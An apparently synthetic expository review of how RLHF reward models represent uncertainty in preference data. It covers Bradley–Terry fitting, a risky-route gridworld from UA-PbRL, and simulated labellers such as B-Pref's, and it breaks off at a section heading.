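# Testbeds for checking whether reward models capture uncertainty in preference data

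## What does it mean for a reward model to capture uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to maximise the total numerical reward it receives. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, because people can recognise a clean table or a helpful answer but cannot easily turn that judgement into a formula over sensor readings or words. Developers therefore often ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and fit a reward model to the answers, which is a function that scores every behaviour. They then train the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, to earn high scores. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

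A reward model's score is a single number, with no indication of how far to trust it. Several groups have therefore proposed reward models that also output a measure of uncertainty. They check these models in testbeds, which are small environments where the experimenter has built in the uncertainty and so knows the right answer.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They picked the better clip or marked the two as equal, and pairs that they could not compare dropped out of the data. To get from these choices to rewards, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the reward of clip $A$, summed over its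 steps. The chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

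$$L(r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the labeller chose $A$, 0 if the labeller chose $B$, and ½ for a tie. A prediction of 0.9 for the clip that the labeller did choose costs 0.11, and the same prediction costs 2.3 if the labeller went the other way. If a single pair has 100 labels and 60 of them favour $A$, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.6, which means a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

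Adding 5 to every reward leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify differences between rewards but never their absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The formula takes only one number for each option, so that is all the reward model produces. For a language model, developers typically take a pretrained network and replace its final output layer with a small head that produces a scalar. Such a model can still express uncertainty about a pair, since two nearby scores amount to a prediction that labels will split, but it can't express uncertainty about either option on its own.

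The omission matters because training a policy searches for high scores and may settle on options whose scores rest on very little evidence. Liu and colleagues observe that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its dataset and still mislead a policy, because optimisation can concentrate on the regions where the model's error is systematically large.

### Two routes to a goal

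Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long route over firm ground or a short route across a patch where it sometimes lurches in a random direction. Labellers compare runs along the two routes, and 60 of 100 labels favour the short one, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels gives the short route a reward 0.41 higher. That difference doesn't show why 40 labels favoured the long route, or how confident we should be in the 60% figure. The example follows a gridworld in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which sets the probability of a label favouring the short route at 0.6.

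The second of those doubts is easy to see if the split came from ten labels, six against four. The fitted gap is still 0.41, but its standard error is about 0.65, so the long route could easily be the better one. With 1,000 labels, the standard error drops to about 0.06. This is scarcity uncertainty, which the literature calls epistemic, and more labels do remove it. If the short route wins all three of its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best and even three labels push the scores towards extremes. Xu and colleagues add a prior, a starting assumption that pulls rewards towards moderate values, partly to prevent this. They worry more that real datasets spread comparisons very unevenly, so a run can rank high because of a handful of labels.

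Label noise is a different kind of uncertainty, in which the same person may give different answers when comparing the same two runs twice. More labels give a more exact estimate of how often people prefer one run, say 60% of the time, but they don't make the next label easier to predict. The Bradley–Terry model includes this noise. In the derivation in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), each option has a fixed reward, a random draw from a fixed distribution is added to it at each comparison, and the labeller picks the option with the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume still more noise, with a 10% chance that the person answers entirely at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious. Their assumption keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and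 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

Now suppose that none of the labellers are noisy. Sixty are in a hurry and would always choose the short route, while forty are carrying something fragile and would always choose the long one. The pooled data look the same as before. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model, such as who the labeller was. More labels from the same mix of people would leave the split at 60 to 40, but a column recording what each labeller was carrying would explain it completely. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The pooled comparisons favour leaving the grants out, although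 the information matters greatly to the minority who need it. The paper also proves that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover how the options rank by average utility across the hidden factor.

The distinction between label noise and hidden context is not sharp. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, treat a labeller's momentary errors as one more hidden variable. A workable test is to attribute an answer to hidden context if some fact the experimenter could have recorded would have predicted it, and to noise otherwise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a less clear case, arguing that some annotation answers carry no preference signal because the person had no preference and answered anyway. These answers look like any others in a table of labels.

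Finally, outcome risk comes from the ground. On a good run the robot crosses the patch quickly, and on a bad one it wanders. Having more labels, or perfectly consistent and unanimous labellers, would not reduce this risk. Whether it shows up in the labels depends on what people judge. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards in the clip, so a lucky crossing counts as a good run. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they judge by regret instead, which is roughly how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the difference as one between judging only outcomes and judging decisions too. The same risk can therefore produce opposite labels, because someone who judges decisions may mark down the lucky crossing on the grounds that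 stepping onto the patch was a bad bet.

Outcome risk also tends to make data scarce. Xu and colleagues point out that random movement spreads the runs over many different paths, so each path gets fewer comparisons. To find out whether a reward model has captured outcome risk or scarcity, an experimenter must vary one without the other.

### What "capturing" would have to mean

All these stories are compatible with the same 60 labels in 100, and the ordinary fit returns 0.41 for each of them. A standard decomposition shows what a better model would have to add. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, gives it in a general form that comes to this for a preference label:

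$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{scarcity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{randomness in the label}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the label favours the short route, $\theta$ ranges over the reward models that remain plausible given the data, and $p_\theta$ is the preference probability under each. If every plausible model gives 0.6, the terms are 0 and 0.24. If half of them give 0.3 and half give 0.9, the terms are 0.09 and 0.15. The total is 0.24 in both cases. Any model that predicts 0.6 therefore gets the total right, but dividing it correctly between the two terms is hard.

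Even a correct split groups four kinds of uncertainty into two terms. The right-hand term includes label noise, hidden context, and outcome risk to the extent that it affects the labels. What counts as uncertainty in the reward also depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the data. *RewardUQ* explains that the Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as fixed and puts all the randomness into the label, so the reward is uncertain only because data are scarce. Other models, such as the Gaussian reward model, which gives each option a mean and variance, move some of the randomness into the reward itself.

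The proposals therefore target different kinds of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues target uncertainty from scarce data. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not model limited data, and that its spread may remain even with infinite data. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) use a predicted variance to capture the randomness of preferences and the disagreement among several models to capture lack of knowledge, but they concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart. So the claim that a reward model "captures uncertainty" is too vague to test. A more precise claim would be that some output of the model, other than the score, rises and falls with one named kind of uncertainty and does not change with the other kinds.

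### Why human labels cannot settle it

Checking the sharper claim requires the true preference probability and, for some models, the true variance. Human data contain neither, because a typical pair has only one label or a few. Fang and colleagues use the share of annotators who prefer a response as a soft label, which keeps more information than a majority vote. But three annotators can only produce shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so the label can never equal a true probability of 0.6.

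Researchers usually measure calibration over many pairs at once. *RewardUQ* sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of labels that agree. This is a sensible check on averages, but it can miss large errors on individual pairs. For example, if half the pairs in a bin have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, a model that predicts 0.6 for all of them is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though each prediction is off by 0.3.

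Having a thousand people label the same pair would give a good estimate of the probability that this crowd prefers one option, but it would not show whether the minority were unsure or had a reason to prefer the other. The variance of the reward is even harder to measure, because nobody observes a reward directly and, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes for one common model, choice probabilities identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale.

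### The parts of a testbed

If the data doesn't include the ground truth, the experimenter can build a synthetic setting where it is known. Such a testbed needs a source of uncertainty, a rule that produces labels, a quantity computed from the learned reward, and a standard to compare that quantity with.

A small synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues has all four. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. The source is a hidden fair coin: below 0.8 an option's utility is the number itself, while from 0.8 upwards it is twice the number on heads and zero on tails. The labelling rule prefers the option with the higher utility given the coin, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The read-out is the mean and variance that the reward model predicts for each option. The standard can be calculated from the set-up. An option's average utility always equals its number, but the standard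 deviation is zero below 0.8 and equals the number from 0.8 upwards. A model that captures this hidden context should show that jump in its predicted variance.

The choice of source and rule limits what a testbed can test. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they varied the number of labels on the robot tasks from 350 to 1,400. This setup can test whether an agent learns its task from few comparisons, but not whether a reward model captures label noise or hidden context, because the labels contain neither. The same limit applies to a rule that ignores the random patch on the short route. If a reward model shows high variance on the patch under that rule, the variance must come from something other than noise or hidden context, most likely scarce comparisons.

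Reward models also differ in which outputs can be used to measure uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives only the gaps between scores. An ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, gives the spread among its members' scores. Christiano and colleagues used that spread to decide which clips to send to people. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. A model that outputs a variance gives a figure for every option, but that figure may not be on the same scale as an ensemble's spread.

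Passing a test is stronger evidence when the standard is stricter. The strictest standard is a known probability or variance, because the reward model's estimate has to match a number. A looser standard is an ordering, where the variance only has to be higher on the patch than off it. The loosest is the trained agent's behavior, such as whether the robot takes the long way round. The robot can do that for reasons unrelated to variance, for example because the reward model gave the long route a higher score.

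## How does a gridworld with a risky region test a reward model?

Xu and colleagues illustrate UA-PbRL (Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning) with a seven-by-seven grid in which a robot must choose between firm ground and a short cut where it lurches. Their method learns a reward model that outputs a variance, then trains a cautious policy on it. The grid is small enough to print the learned reward of every cell, so readers can compare the variance with the training data.

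### The grid and its data

An agent moves up, down, left or right through a grid in which walls block some cells. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Inside the risky region, the environment has a 0.1 probability of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. Xu and colleagues drew three layouts. In the first, Gridworld 1, a safe route and a risky route both appear, from the printed rewards, to start in the bottom-left corner and end near the top of the right-hand edge. The safe route follows the left and top edges and takes 13 moves. The shortest route through the risky region, which is at the bottom right, takes 11.

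Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of policy, one for each route, and recorded 500 runs of each. They sampled uniformly from these runs and compared 5,000 pairs of eight-step segments. The reward model learned from this fixed dataset and could not request more labels.

A simulated labeller preferred a risky segment to a safe one with probability 0.6, because the risky route is shorter and so better on average. The probability depends only on which policy produced the segment, so a clean crossing and a risky segment that wanders are equally likely to be preferred to a safe one. With equal numbers of risky and safe segments, only about half of the 5,000 pairs would compare a risky segment with a safe one. Xu and colleagues give no labelling rule for pairs in which both segments follow the same route.

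### How the comparison counts become uneven

Safe and risky runs make up roughly equal shares of the 5,000 comparisons, but the safe runs repeat more often. Outside the risky region the agent moves as intended, so the safe runs are nearly identical. A fixed route of 13 moves contains only six different eight-move segments, and every comparison involving a given segment adds to the data on it. The risky runs vary, so few of their comparisons involve the same segment.

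Xu and colleagues counted the comparisons for each distinct segment:

| Layout | Minimum | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 94 | 1,277 |
| Gridworld 2 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 225 | 1,011 |
| Gridworld 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 166 | 617 |

The Gridworld 1 dataset is lopsided by design. Most segments appear in 3 to 11 comparisons, but one appears in 1,277. Each of the 5,000 comparisons has two places for segments, so that one segment fills about 13% of the 10,000 places.

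Noisy movement probably doesn't account for all of this variety. The chance that no action is replaced during eight steps in the risky region is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. Some random replacements match the chosen action, so the chance that the agent moves as intended on all eight steps is about 54%. A risky policy that always aimed for the same path would therefore repeat itself about half the time. But Gridworld 1 has several equally short paths through the region, and Xu and colleagues mention randomness in the policy itself as a possible source of diversity. The risky route thus differs from the safe one in three ways at once: its movement is noisy, its paths vary more, and each of its segments has fewer comparisons.

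### Counting wins and losses

UA-PbRL treats each segment as a player in a tournament and keeps track of how much evidence there is about its win rate. It does this with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean and variance of

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

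Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each win adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each loss adds 1 to $\beta$. A segment that wins 3 of 5 comparisons has a Beta(4,3) distribution, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of about 0.175. One that wins 60 of 100 has Beta(61,41), with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.048. For a segment that wins about half of 1,277 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 0.014.

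In small discrete environments, these counts can come straight from the dataset. For continuous tasks, where almost no two runs are identical, Xu and colleagues train a neural network to predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the segment, so that data on one segment can inform the predictions for similar segments.

The width of a Beta distribution measures little besides how scarce the comparisons are, because it depends only on the label counts and not on why the labels split. A workshop paper on an earlier version of the method, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds. The 2025 paper instead attributes it to scarce comparisons, which fits the calculation much better. A later paper, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, uses a Beta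 prior again, this time for preferences that differ between groups of users.

### From counts to a reward

To convert win rates into rewards, UA-PbRL adapts a ranking algorithm from Newman (2022), *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to game results. If a player has reward $r$, Newman calls $s = e^r$ the player's strength and scales the strengths so that the average player has a strength of 1. A player's strength is then the odds of beating the average player, and the reward is the logarithm of those odds.

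To keep an unbeaten record from producing an infinite reward, Newman adds a prior under which every chance of beating the average player is equally likely before any games. The effect is the same as giving each player one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the average player. Xu and colleagues replace these with $\alpha$ wins and $\beta$ losses, learned from the dataset. The reward that fits the fictitious and real games best is the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable value given the prior and the data. To find it, they repeat the update

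$$r_{\text{new}} = \log \frac{\dfrac{\alpha}{s+1} + \sum_j w_j\,\dfrac{s_j}{s+s_j}}{\dfrac{\beta}{s+1} + \sum_j \ell_j\,\dfrac{1}{s+s_j}},$$

where $s$ is the segment's current strength, $s_j$ is the strength of opponent $j$, and $w_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the segment's wins and losses against that opponent.

If every opponent is exactly average, all the denominators equal $s+1$ and cancel, so the update reduces to $\log\frac{\alpha + \text{wins}}{\beta + \text{losses}}$. A segment with 3 wins in 5 has a reward of $\log(3/2)$, or 0.41, from its raw record. Newman's prior lowers this to $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, while the learned prior, Beta(4,3), lowers it only to $\log(7/5)$, or 0.34. For a segment with 60 wins in 100, the reward is 0.40 under either prior.

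With a prior, a short record moves the reward less than a long one, as intended. But the learned prior already contains the three wins and two losses that the formula then adds again. Counting this evidence twice makes it look stronger than it is, so the learned prior restrains short records less than Newman's version does, although they need restraint most.

### Where the standard deviation comes from

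The update produces a single best value. The spread in the reward maps comes from a separate transformer, which takes a run up to the current step and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for that step's reward. During training, Xu and colleagues use $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to sample a reward for each step, then sum the rewards over the segment. They apply the update $K$ times to this sum and adjust the transformer to reduce the squared difference between the original and updated sums.

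According to Xu and colleagues' theorem, the update converges to the same value from any starting point, so all the random draws for a segment should end up at that value, leaving no spread to learn. However, they acknowledge that the target values may not have reached the optimum after $K$ rounds, and they rely on this. They argue that the remaining variation reflects the uncertainty in the data, because larger $\alpha$ and $\beta$ hold the estimates more firmly in place.

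That makes the variance depend on when the updates stop. In the example with average opponents, the result doesn't depend on $s$, so every draw reaches the same value after one round, whether the segment has 5 comparisons or 100. Real opponents are not all average, so convergence takes longer. But Newman designed the algorithm for speed, and in a simulated tournament with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it came close to its final fit after two rounds. Xu and colleagues do not list a value for $K$ among their hyperparameters.

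Some link between leftover spread and scarcity is still plausible. If the opponents' rewards are also random draws, their errors would average out for a segment with hundreds of opponents but matter more for a segment with three. The ordering could then be correct, but the size of the deviation would depend on $K$, which is unrelated to how much uncertainty the data leave.

The training loss adds a second problem. Suppose the updates do converge, to a value $c$. A random draw with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected squared distance from $c$ of

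$$(c-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero. Stopping early doesn't obviously help. If each draw has moved only part of the way towards $c$, the loss is a fraction of the same distance and still favours a $\sigma$ of zero. As published, then, the loss should push the deviation towards zero everywhere if training lasts long enough. A higher deviation on one route may partly mean that the network has had less practice on it. Less practice and fewer comparisons would go together on this grid, because the safe segments repeat so often.

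### What the reward maps show

In Gridworld 1, the cells along the safe route have a mean reward of about −0.05 and standard deviations of at most 0.003. The cells in and around the risky region have means between −0.010 and 0.007 and standard deviations of 0.046 to 0.088. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward model has captured the uncertainty in the dataset, since the risky rewards have a higher mean and a higher variance. The policy they train on these rewards penalises bad outcomes and takes the safe route.

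The means agree well with the labels. Eight safe steps at −0.052 add up to about −0.42, and eight risky steps add up to roughly zero. The gap of 0.42 is almost exactly the 0.41 that the Bradley–Terry model requires for a preference probability of 0.6. Zero has no special meaning here because the method sets the average segment to zero, and the risky cells are probably near it because most of the distinct segments are risky. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.4 in Gridworld 3 and closer to 0.6 in Gridworld 2, which would correspond to a preference probability of about 0.64.

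The deviations are also less regular in the other two layouts. In Gridworld 2, they range from 0.008 to 0.023 on the safe side and from 0.073 to 0.126 on the risky side. In Gridworld 3, they reach 0.042 in the safe cells. One cell on the risky side of Gridworld 2 has a mean of −0.087, lower than that of any safe cell, so the claim that risky regions have higher means holds for the region as a whole but not for every cell.

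Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the preference probability raised to 0.7 and 0.8, which would increase the Bradley–Terry gap over a segment from 0.41 to 0.85 and 1.39, respectively. They report that the difference in means grew while the difference in variance stayed about the same, and infer that the uncertainty comes mainly from the dataset.

This check is useful because it shows that the extra variance on the risky route isn't a side effect of the route's higher reward. It provides less evidence about which feature of the dataset matters, because the three runs changed only the preference probability, so noisy movement, varied paths and scarce comparisons still occurred together. The runs also provide little evidence about label noise. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the variance of a single label from 0.24 to 0.16, but that noise is a property of the pair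 being compared. If it affected the learned variance, it might well change both routes by a similar amount and leave the difference between them unchanged.

### What the variance is tracking

The true reward on this grid is deterministic and is 0 in every cell except the goal, both inside and outside the risky region. A reward model that matched the true reward exactly would show no variance anywhere, so any variance in the maps comes from the data and the method. A measure of scarcity should reflect the data, so this variance is acceptable for that purpose, but the red region of the map does not show where rewards are risky.

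How scarce the risky data is depends on whether we count segments or cells. Xu and colleagues count whole segments, and by that measure the risky route has very little data for each one, but the maps show cells. The comparisons have 10,000 places for segments, which contain 80,000 steps in total, about half of them on each route. The safe route has twelve cells, with around 3,300 steps each, and the risky route has about twenty, with around 2,000 each. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so scarcity per cell would make the risky deviations about 1.3 times as large as the safe ones on average, but on the map they are about 40 times as large.

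The evidence from individual cells is also mixed. All the risky runs in Gridworld 1 seem to pass through a corridor on the right-hand edge, where the deviation falls from 0.072 to 0.046 toward the goal. That fits the idea that the reward is more certain in frequently visited cells. But the corner where both routes apparently begin, which every run should visit, has a deviation of 0.074.

The large ratio and the odd corner may both arise because the network's output depends on the whole run so far. That history is nearly the same each time the agent enters a safe cell but varies when it enters a risky one. If the printed deviation pools all visits to a cell, it includes the differences between histories as well as the $\sigma$ that the network predicted on each visit. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they turned step-by-step outputs into one figure per cell, so readers can't use the maps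 to separate the effect of history from the predicted $\sigma$.

The testbed offers a stricter standard than an ordering, because the comparison counts imply how large the uncertainty should be. On the reward scale, 3 wins in 5 leave a standard deviation of about 0.8, and 1,277 comparisons with an even record leave about 0.06. If errors at different steps are independent, the maps' deviations of 0.08 per risky step and 0.002 per safe step combine over eight steps to 0.23 and 0.006. Both are too small. The network can pool similar risky segments, which would justify a figure well below 0.8. But pooling every comparison of a safe segment would only reduce the safe figure to about 0.03, still five times what the map shows. This rough calculation suggests that the maps order the uncertainties correctly but get their size wrong.

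It's also unclear how much of the pattern is specific to UA-PbRL, because every published gridworld map comes from that method. An ordinary reward model has no variance to map, but an ensemble would have been an easy comparison. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses the disagreement between several reward models as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore. Xu and colleagues include a five-member version of this approach in their maze experiments but do not map its disagreement on the grid. Its members would have trained on the same lopsided data and might well have disagreed most in the same places. A map from UA-PbRL with a uniform prior instead of the learned one, a variant they tested on simulated robots, would also have been informative. If that map looked the same as the published one, the Beta counts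 would not be responsible for the contrast.

Sixteen cells in Gridworld 1 have a printed reward of 0.000 ± 0.000, which Xu and colleagues do not explain. Many are presumably walls, where no reward applies. But the one where the two routes meet is apparently the goal, and the entire bottom row of Gridworld 3 has the same value, so some may be open cells that no run entered. For such a cell, an uncertainty of zero would be the worst possible prediction, since it would mean complete certainty where there is no data. A trained network is unlikely to output exactly zero so many times, so these entries are more likely to be blanks in the plot than predictions. If so, the maps leave out any open cells without data, where a measure of data scarcity should be highest.

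## How is the chance of each preference specified?

The risky gridworld generates its labels from a single number, the 0.6 chance that a risky segment beats a safe one. Other testbeds calculate this chance from the true reward, add deliberate errors, or have the labeller weigh up a gamble. The method limits what a test can show, because a reward model can only learn about uncertainty that affects the labels or the comparison counts.

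### A fixed probability for each kind of behaviour

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Preference probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to reward gaps of 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386. If the risky segment is preferred to the safe one with probability 0.6, and pairs of two safe or two risky segments are decided by a coin toss, an ordinary reward model can predict every preference probability exactly without any variance. It only has to give every safe segment a reward of 0 and every risky segment a reward of 0.405. Any meaningful variance learned from such labels has to come from how often each segment was compared.

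This rule barely depends on the true reward on the grid. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so a labeller who added up rewards would call most pairs of eight-step segments a tie. Xu and colleagues chose 0.6 to make the labels favour risky behaviour, so that they could test whether a cautious policy would avoid it anyway. They also used 0.6 in PointMaze, a continuous version of the grid in which the agent steers a ball, with 2,000 comparisons of 100-step segments. The gap of 0.405 is 0.004 per step in PointMaze and 0.05 per step on the grid, so readers can't compare per-step variances from the two testbeds without rescaling them.

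Changing the probability also changes the size of scarcity uncertainty on the reward scale. With 100 labels in each case, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.20 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.25 at 0.8. A correct measure of scarcity uncertainty should therefore have grown by around a fifth when Xu and colleagues raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8. They describe the difference in variance as relatively stable, which does not rule out a change of that size.

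Fixed probabilities are harder to use with three kinds of behaviour, because the reward gaps between them have to add up. If a short cut beats a main road with probability 0.6, and the main road beats a detour with probability 0.6, the short cut must beat the detour with probability 0.69. If an experimenter sets all three probabilities to 0.6, no set of fixed rewards can match the labels. A Gaussian reward model can match them almost perfectly by giving either the short cut or the detour a much larger variance than the other two routes. That variance would be an artefact of the inconsistent probabilities, since the experimenter made no route noisier than another.

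### Noise that depends on the reward gap

A more common rule starts from the true reward. Write $R(A)$ for the true rewards in segment $A$, added up. The simulated labeller prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(A)-R(B)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistent the labeller is. At $\beta = 0$ every label is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the labeller always picks the higher reward. For a gap of 2, the better segment wins 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 1$. Close pairs get noisy labels and lopsided pairs get reliable ones, whereas a fixed probability gives every pair of a safe and a risky segment the same noise.

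An ordinary reward model can fit these labels exactly as well, because the rule is the Bradley–Terry model with every reward multiplied by $\beta$. A reward gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.2$ gives the same preference probabilities as a gap of 0.4 with $\beta = 1$. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* mostly leaves out the noise parameter for this reason. If $\beta$ doubles, the learned reward gaps should double too. A variance that appeared because the labels became more consistent would be hard to explain.

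### A threshold rule with no label noise

Xu and colleagues used a rule with no randomness for their two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a three-segment Swimmer. Each robot travels to a goal past a region where its movement is noisy, and its reward at every step is a tenth of its velocity minus its distance from the goal. The team trained one agent for high average returns and another for good worst-case returns, then sampled 100 runs from each and compared 5,000 pairs of 100-step segments. If two segments differ in reward by more than 10, the labeller picks the one with the higher reward. Otherwise it picks the one with more steps in the noisy region.

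A difference of 10 over 100 steps is 0.1 per step, or about a tenth of a unit of distance. The Ant starts roughly 8.5 units from its goal, so two segments from different stretches of the route will usually differ by far more than the threshold. Reward probably determines most of the labels, and the preference for risky steps determines the labels for pairs with similar rewards. There is no label noise, since the same pair always gets the same label. Outcome risk can still affect the labels, because noisy movement changes how far the robot gets and therefore the segment's reward.

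The rule can also contradict itself. Take three segments:

- $A$ has a reward of 0 and 20 risky steps.
- $B$ has a reward of 6 and 10 risky steps.
- $C$ has a reward of 12 and no risky steps.

$A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, because both gaps are under 10 and the riskier segment wins. But $C$ beats $A$, because that gap is 12. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair, as it would if the labeller chose at random. A Gaussian reward model with independent draws can't reproduce the cycle either, since it always makes the option with the higher mean more likely to win. So a reward model could show near-total uncertainty about three pairs that the labeller always judges the same way. How often this happens depends on how many close pairs the robot data contain, which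 Xu and colleagues do not report.

### Simulated labellers that make errors

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around labellers with known faults. Their labeller handles each pair in four steps:

1. If neither segment's reward reaches a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the two rewards are closer than an equality threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the logistic rule, after multiplying the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step segment by $\gamma^{H-t}$, which gives later steps more weight when $\gamma$ is below 1.
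4. It reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

For pairs that get past the first two steps, this comes to

$$P(A \succ B) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\gamma(A)-R_\gamma(B)]\big),$$

where $R_\gamma$ is the weighted sum of rewards. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect labeller, the oracle, and change one setting at a time. The last two columns below give the resulting chance that the segment with the higher true reward wins.

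| Labeller | Setting changed | Reward gap of 0.2 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | 1 | 1 |
| Random | $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Indifferent | Equality threshold above 0 | Tie if the threshold exceeds 0.2, otherwise 1 | Tie if the threshold exceeds 2, otherwise 1 |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | 1, or no label if both segments are poor | 1, or no label if both segments are poor |
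| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 or 0, depending on when the rewards came | 1 or 0, depending on when the rewards came |

The random and mistaken labellers both add label noise, but only the random labeller's noise fits the ordinary model. A mistaken labeller gets 90% of labels right whatever the reward gap between the segments. In the ordinary model, a probability of 0.9 requires a reward gap of 2.2. With three segments in order of quality, the gap between the best and the worst would therefore be 4.4, and the model would predict that the best is preferred 98.8% of the time. The mistaken labeller still prefers it only 90% of the time. A learner can remove this misfit by including $\epsilon$ in its own formula. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random answers are right half the time, so this assumption amounts to an $\epsilon$ of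 0.05, half the B-Pref setting.

The skipping labeller removes comparisons between two poor segments and labels the rest correctly. This leaves fewer comparisons involving poor behaviour, so a good measure of scarcity should be higher for that behaviour. Of the six labellers, this one comes closest to creating scarcity on purpose.

The short-sighted labeller gives the last step full weight, a step ten earlier a weight of 0.35, and a step fifty earlier a weight of 0.005. It therefore prefers a run that starts badly and ends well to one that does the reverse. The labeller is perfectly consistent, but a reward model that weights all steps equally cannot represent these preferences and may fit the resulting conflicts as random noise.

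Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Both algorithms did fairly well when every label was correct but often did poorly with the random and mistaken labellers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs helped more than the oracle's perfect labels. One plausible reason is that a tie indicates that two rewards are close, while the oracle gives the same answer for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 100.

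The benchmark scores a trained agent by the true reward it earns, as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earns, or by its success rate for the robot arms. This score measures how well an algorithm learns from faulty labels, but not whether the reward model's predicted probabilities reflect the faults. The settings would allow that check. For instance, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a well-calibrated model should never predict a preference probability above 0.9. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, describes five of the six labellers, omitting the random one.

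### Labels on how a gamble turned out

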